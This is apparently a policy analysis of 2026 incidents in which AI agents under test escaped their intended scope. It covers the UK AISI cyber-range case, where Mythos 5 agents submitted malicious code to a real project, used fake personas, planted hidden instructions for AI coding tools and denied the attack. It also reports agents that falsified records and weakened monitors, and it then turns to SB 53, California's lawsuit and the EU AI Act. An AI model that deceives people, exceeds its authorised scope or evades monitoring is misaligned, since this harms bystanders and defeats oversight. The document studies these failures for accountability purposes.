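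Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, spoke at a conference on the day Anthropic announced its terms. She said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are testing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights. An evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of its harness, the software that connects it to tools, because a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. Hugging Face has an interest in the subject because it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

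An evaluator working inside a company can study agents as staff actually use them, in the same harness. The results will still be hard to compare directly, because the four groups at OpenAI are each asking different questions, which also differ from METR's at Anthropic. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other groups do the same, readers will be able to compare how much freedom each evaluator had, but not how safe the companies are.

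Cotra thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. This is a reason to doubt any safety certificate an embedded evaluator might issue. It is also a reason to embed evaluators, because someone who can examine a model at several stages of training has some chance of telling whether it improved or merely learned the test.

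Gyges lists revocable access last and treats it as the least important objection. It may deserve more weight, because it makes the others harder to fix. METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave, and more expertise or hiring would not change that. Gyges argues that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish, and chose not to.

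Anthropic would find it harder to end the arrangement quietly than the companies in METR's spring assessment, which could have withdrawn without anyone knowing. The public knows that METR is there and would notice if its reports stopped. Other companies and governments would ask what METR had been about to publish. The prospect of that scrutiny discourages Anthropic from backing out, but it accepted similar scrutiny in February, when it withdrew its promise to pause.

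## The UK AI Security Institute's own testing incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents under test at AISI, the British government's testing body, tried to trick strangers into running malicious code. This was less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. AISI runs dangerous evaluations on its own computers, with its own staff and safeguards, while the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI use the companies' systems and follow the companies' rules. The incident happened even though AISI sells no AI products and its tests should therefore be free of the commercial pressure that OpenAI's employees complained about.

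### What AISI is and how it gets models

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, its job is to assess new models before and after release, alongside its own safety research. It is among the best-equipped outside testers. The Star reported that it has £360 million in government funding, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

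Companies give AISI their models by choice. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that AISI was getting early access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan defended this voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. AISI has no legal power over the companies and has not asked for any. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

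The weakness of this position became clear in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri relay a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but it had no legal way to shorten the wait. Its access therefore also depends on the goodwill of the US government, which has influence over the companies.

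### What the agents did

The agents had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks, and find a protected piece of data. To compare a new range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
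|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 clearly did worst, but the table provides little evidence about the five models with clean records. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly among those five, each had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident (0.79⁹). The nine bad Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. As in OpenAI's tests, agents that were supposed to work separately helped each other.

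A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of its run from AISI's technical report. The agent found a real open-source project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, invented people to vouch for the code, wrote to the maintainers under false names, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. After someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and posted a supporting review from a second account, timed to look independent.

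None of AISI's safeguards protected the people its agent targeted. The project's maintainer refused to approve the code. Another member of the public, who suspected that it was malicious, opened it inside an isolated environment. The code worked and briefly gave the agent access to that environment. A less careful person might have run it on an ordinary computer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Unlike Hugging Face, which had a security team and automated monitoring when OpenAI's agents attacked it, these people had only their own caution and no reason to expect an attack from a government laboratory.

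AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which is fair if harm means stolen data or a damaged system. But the agent also deceived strangers and took up their time in an experiment they had not agreed to join.

### Why the test made this possible

AISI had given the agents open internet access to make the testing realistic and to let them download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Willison was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets.

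The need for realism only partly justifies the open connection. An agent can download tools from a list of approved sites without being able to write to strangers, and AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Like OpenAI with its monitors, AISI had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it to the test that most needed it. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

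The instructions were also at fault. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

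Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, holds the people who designed such tests responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her criticism is useful because it points to decisions that AISI could have made differently. But the agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs, with the same internet access and no filters. The test design made the attacks possible, but differences between the models must also explain part of why they happened.

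The last gap was that nobody monitored the runs as they happened. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which does similar work and may be inclined to sympathise, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said more bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring."

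### Detection and response

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which people commonly use to disguise where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began checking the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off all its users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the NCSC and other authorities.

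AISI responded well, but it was lucky to be alerted. General security monitoring picked up an unusual kind of traffic, not the deception. If the agent had contacted the same people over an ordinary connection, AISI might not have noticed until someone reviewed the records. By 28 July, the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

AISI published its account on 4 August, together with a 35-page technical report. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosted the project. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

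AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring that can flag or block actions, and review how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made the changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing that week. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

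The pause lasted about two months, while OpenAI's pause in its hacking tests in early July lasted two days. AISI also publicly stated its conditions for restarting before it met them. But like the companies, AISI wrote the conditions itself and decided when it had met them.

### How AISI compares with the companies

| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four break-ins | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
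| How agents reached the internet | Through flaws in a shared service | Through a connection nobody knew about | AISI allowed it |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's security team |
| From the first attack to discovery by the tester | Nine days | Up to seven months | Up to three days |
| From alert to stopping the runs | Five and a half hours, on 19 July | No alert at the time | Within an hour |
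| From discovery to public disclosure | One day, after Hugging Face had gone public | About a week for the first three | One week |

AISI was faster than OpenAI on every measure except disclosure. OpenAI announced its role sooner, but its detailed report took another five weeks. AISI published its count of runs, its main mistakes and a full technical report together after a week.

Several things could explain the faster response. AISI had less to lose by stopping the test because it had no product waiting for the results. Its review was also much easier, since staff could go through all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. And within minutes, AISI's alert led staff to a malicious submission on a public website, which is harder to explain away than scanning inside a research network. One incident is not enough to tell which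 of these explanations is right, so it is weak evidence that a public body will always respond faster.

The incident is more informative about prevention. AISI had no shareholders or competitors, yet it ran a dangerous test with too few network controls and nobody monitoring it. Commercial pressure may make such mistakes more likely, but it can't be their only cause. AISI and both companies kept using test methods that had been tolerable with weaker models, and each changed its methods only after agents had attacked somebody.

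Martin objects to treating all these incidents as the same, because the agents did not all reach the internet in the same way. This difference affects which fixes would work. A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI but not AISI, whose agents never tried to leave their sandbox. Live monitoring could have helped in every case.

### Testing the model's share of the blame

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers later tried to work out why Mythos 5 had attacked. They replayed the most serious run, starting just before the agent submitted its malicious code. A simulator with no internet access made up realistic responses to everything the agent did.

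An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 included. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it about the attack, it mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

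AISI chose not to give explicit prohibitions, but this result suggests that a clear rule at the start might have prevented most of the damage. Information alone did not stop the model, while an order stopped it in 88% of runs. The experiment can't show how much damage a rule would have prevented, because it had only 25 runs and the researchers put the order in the summary, not in the original instructions. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% would be too high for an agent that can contact the public.

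The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. In about nine out of ten answers, it cited a file for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project as a sign that the project was a planted target, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found that all the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task. They describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect because, although AISI could read the model's complete written reasoning, it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, and only Anthropic could trace the behaviour to its source.

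The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was unique to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. Anthropic's newer models had some of the lowest rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were taking an alignment test. They may have improved, or they may have behaved well only because they thought they were being tested.

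Simulation lets AISI run such tests without endangering anyone, but it makes the results harder to trust. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI had originally given models internet access to get realistic behaviour, and it can't get quite the same realism from a simulator that the models recognise as fake. It will probably need both simulated and live tests, with strict limits on any that touch real systems. The pressure on those limits is growing. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had yet built.

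### Who checks AISI

AISI investigated its own incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic had investigated theirs. In August it said it intended to have METR do an independent review and was still discussing the scope. By late October, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access. The review does not seem to have appeared by early December, four months after AISI announced the plan. By comparison, METR and Redwood had published their findings on OpenAI four weeks after agreeing to investigate.

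The delay may have a good reason, since METR had also taken on work at both companies. But until the review appears, readers have to rely mainly on AISI and on Anthropic, which made the model responsible for most of the trouble. The two worked closely together, and a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts. AISI's openness also had limits. It declined an interview with Scientific American, and the British government did not make its staff available either.

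The companies could check AISI because they control its access to models. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that OpenAI has said it will review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests to enable internet access and what conditions should stop a test. Stricter conditions would probably have helped in July, but they would also give a company more say over how an outside body tests its models. A company could cite safety to refuse a test whose results it feared.

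Common rules for all testers would reduce that risk, because a company could insist on those rules but not invent its own. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments. Martin is wary of passing a new law after each incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability could deal with the immediate failures in testing. Liability would give testers a reason to take care, but the people the agents targeted in this case suffered little measurable loss, so they might have had little to sue for.

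## California's transparency law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

METR and AISI can publish what they learn about an AI company, but they cannot give it orders. California can, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered there. In September 2025, the state became the first in the US to pass a law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models. That law had little effect on OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Four months after the break-in, California sued the company under much older laws.

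### Who SB 53 covers and what it requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom signed SB 53 only after Wiener softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

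The law as enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which are companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million the year before, and most of the duties apply only to large developers. A model can count before its release, so the law can cover research models that are only used internally.

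A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to serious incidents. But the company decides what it promises. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

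This gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can, because a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. A company can also drop a promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. According to Forlini, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking the law at least three times, by releasing the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any risk tiers for them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework, under which it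 had assessed these models, remained the foundation of its approach.

That reply is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI chose the four categories itself, so it has little basis for calling them unreasonable. In February, a watchdog made a similar accusation about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed that too (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project cannot sue over either dispute under SB 53, because only the state's attorney general can.

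### Internal use, whistleblowers and penalties

Under SB 53, a framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and the risk that an internal model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. The summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another "reasonable schedule" by telling the agency. They are exempt from the state's public records law.

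A company must publish a separate transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means giving it to outsiders to use. Giving it to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage in July, so the company never had to publish a report on it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with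 officers and directors every quarter, except that a report does not go to those accused in it.

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the July attack might have qualified for whistleblower protection under SB 53, depending on their jobs and on whether the danger they described was catastrophic. An anonymous report would also have gone to the company's directors, who could have overruled the executives. But SB 53 does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, so talking to the New York Times was legally riskier for the employees than writing to the attorney general.

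A large developer that violates its framework, fails to file a required report or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. The three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint would cost OpenAI at most $3 million if each counted as one violation. OpenAI can easily afford that, so the law relies mostly on the embarrassment of a public case to deter violations.

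### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition depends partly on what SB 53 calls a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

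| Type of critical safety incident | The July attack | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | An unsupervised cyberattack, but with no known harm near the required scale | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
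| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records of their actions | Arguable |

The rule on deception has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company, so the exception probably does not apply.

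The other conditions are harder to meet. The false entries that METR found in some transcripts look like deception aimed at OpenAI's controls. But METR considered them small trials, and OpenAI denies that any tampering it observed reached its graders or monitors. The state would also have to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and SB 53 does not define how large an increase is material.

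OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report, though this is less clear than early coverage suggested. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's conclusion that the incident fell outside the disclosure rules. If OpenAI filed a confidential report anyway, the public might not know, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027 and must leave out the companies' names.

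The argument that OpenAI should have filed a report is stronger for the incidents it disclosed in October, in which agents doing internal coding work weakened one of its monitoring systems. The agents were not taking a test, so the exception cannot apply. The state would still need evidence of deception and of increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI did not rate these incidents among its most severe.

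The gap in the law was partly deliberate. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, amendments had narrowed some types of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting every strange thing an agent does, but it means that officials learn of a dangerous pattern only after somebody has been hurt, when an earlier report might have prevented the injury. California already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company hacked by an AI agent may have to disclose the attack even though the agent's developer does not have to.

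### Attempts to change or override the law

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

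The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly have met this definition, because the agents downloaded private code. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July would not have met it, because OpenAI is not a third party. The messages that agents left each other for months on OpenAI's package service would not have met it either, although a report on them would have been the most useful warning. OpenAI's proposal would therefore cover attacks on other companies but not many of the failures that lead to them.

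One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. This is possible, but large developers already have to maintain safety frameworks, and monitoring would cost them little compared with training a model. Whether the rule is good also matters more than OpenAI's motive.

The legislature's session ended ten days after OpenAI's request, which left little time to change the law in 2026. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, starting by January 2027. This annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which is where the law fell short in July.

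Federal law can override SB 53. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress could override SB 53 directly, but Brookings describes the federal debate over AI rules as stalled. A comprehensive bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still before Congress in November 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

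New York was still considering its own law when California acted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

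The office may be the most useful difference. California sends its reports to a disaster agency, while New York will have staff whose main job is to understand AI developers. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that companies have to report.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in late summer. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, its commercial arm, in San Francisco Superior Court.

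The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework.

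According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as losing control, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a group of 700 agents that broke into a company could each count as one incident.

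Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, OpenAI gave Bonta much less than it gave METR, though it had invited METR and Bonta was looking for evidence to use against it.

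At least one part of the complaint seems to contradict OpenAI's public account. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity, and its later technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July. Either OpenAI has given two accounts or the state has misunderstood one of them. Whether OpenAI detected the activity itself matters in judging how well its monitoring worked.

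No court has yet tested these allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so OpenAI need not formally answer before mid-December. On 22 November Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Why the state used older laws

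The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is a public nuisance law, which lets the state act against something that interferes with a community's shared rights, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air.

Bonta could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because breaking another law may also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. His allegation that OpenAI ignored its own policies resembles a claim that it breached SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework. But his two lead claims do not require him to prove that what happened in July was a critical safety incident, or to settle which of OpenAI's two frameworks is binding. Under its own terms, SB 53 also does not limit remedies under existing law, so OpenAI cannot argue that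 complying with SB 53 protects it from other claims.

The older laws also offer more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Under them, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

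The total penalty may not be trivial, because it depends on what the court counts as a violation. The table below shows the total under four possible ways to count, with two defendants each paying $2,500 per violation.

| Possible unit of violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each acknowledged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
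| Each action the agents took in the attack, as alleged | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each misled customer (invented number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

Courts have accepted large numbers of violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. The penalties, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law, were $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 misleading communications. If a court counted violations the same way here, OpenAI's public assurances about safety would cost it far more in penalties than the attack itself.

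Criminal law would have been hard to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that carried out the same attack would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But that law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face.

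The claim about misleading statements seems stronger than the nuisance claim. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, yet ran the July hacking tests without monitoring the agents' reasoning. The state will still have to identify particular statements that were likely to deceive people. For the nuisance claim, it must connect an attack on one company to a danger to the community. Barmann reports that the complaint cites possible interference with power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked no power grid and that the state is asking the court to punish a harm that has not happened.

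Bonta also had some influence over OpenAI through an earlier agreement. In October 2025 he let OpenAI restructure after winning concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Politico reported, as summarised by Drecksler (2026), that this binding agreement required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

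The agreement gave Bonta an existing relationship with OpenAI and a promise to judge its conduct by. It did not prevent the July tests, and the complaint's title page lists no claim for breach of contract. A promise to prioritise safety is hard to enforce on its own, because OpenAI can point to the safety work it did and the state would have to prove it should have done more. The promise may be more useful as evidence that OpenAI knew what the state expected.

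Other states have also turned to consumer protection law. In August, Alabama's attorney general began investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of states had already sent a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. The letter was only a demand, and OpenAI decided when to resume its work.

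### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement to Boone for *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for reporting misalignment. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, a claim that conflicts with the allegation of obstruction.

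Pusateri is right that the problem is common. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and agents being tested at AISI attacked members of the public. Without comparable figures from other companies, nobody can tell whether 80 losses of control is an unusually high number. OpenAI may have searched its records more thoroughly than some rivals.

But other companies' failures would not excuse misleading statements by OpenAI. California also has reason to start with OpenAI, because its agents carried out the most damaging known attack and its staff had several warnings beforehand. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is right, OpenAI made a lawsuit more likely by withholding information.

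Four days before Bonta sued OpenAI, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents gained access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The nonprofits ask only for court orders. Unlike Bonta, they must have lost money or property themselves to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, because they are private plaintiffs.

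### What a court can do, and how late

A court can force OpenAI to answer questions that METR agreed not to ask. Bonta's lawyers can seek internal emails, question staff under oath and demand records of every incident behind the figure of 80. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it for disobeying. OpenAI could ask the judge to keep sensitive records secret, so the public may see only part of what the state obtains.

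A court can also order changes that OpenAI does not want, such as live monitoring of every hacking test, and OpenAI could not drop that requirement when a release date approached. OpenAI's own rules on monitoring and pauses are stricter than they were in July, but the company can change them. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire. OpenAI chose both dates and resumed training the day after it received the subpoena.

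The lawsuit came too late to help Hugging Face, because the agents did serious damage within hours and the state took four months to sue. A trial could take years, though a judge can issue a temporary order sooner if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm. But OpenAI has replaced its leading public model more than once since July, so the court may rule on safeguards that are no longer in use.

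A court would also find it difficult to write a good order. An order to use "adequate safeguards" would leave as much room for interpretation as OpenAI's own framework. A precise order to monitor the agents' written reasoning would be easy to enforce, but it would lose its value if future models stopped reasoning in words people can read. Judges are not experts in this field, and they cannot revise an order every few months.

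US courts and prosecutors have dealt with similar problems in other industries by appointing independent monitors, who work inside a company and report to the court or the government. A settlement could give evaluators like METR's team this role at OpenAI, with access that the company could not withdraw. The monitors could watch the work as it happened and ask the judge to step in, which would avoid much of the delay.

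The case may also make AI companies less open. Boone reports that the complaint cites as evidence against OpenAI the company's October disclosure about its monitoring system and a research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. Lawyers at other companies will notice that OpenAI published these findings voluntarily. If SB 53 required companies to report such incidents whether or not anyone was hurt, they would have less to gain by staying silent.

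## The EU AI Act and its exemption for research

California sued OpenAI under laws that predate AI agents, whereas the European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act of 2024. To enforce it, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, examine models and impose large fines. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But it mainly regulates products, and most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

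### What the Act leaves out

The main exemption, Article 2(8), covers "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service, according to the current text reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. Putting into service means supplying an AI system to its first user, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. Only systems, such as an agent with its tools, can be put into service, not the model inside.

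Researchers who use the exemption must still obey other EU law, such as the data protection rules, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". In the Act, that phrase refers to planned trials of a system, in its intended role, outside the laboratory. It does not seem to cover the OpenAI case, in which agents attacked real companies after getting out of a test that was planned as closed.

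Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's model for studying proteins would probably qualify. An AI company would find it hard to show that science was its only purpose, and Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, deals separately with "product-oriented research". OpenAI would therefore rely mainly on Article 2(8).

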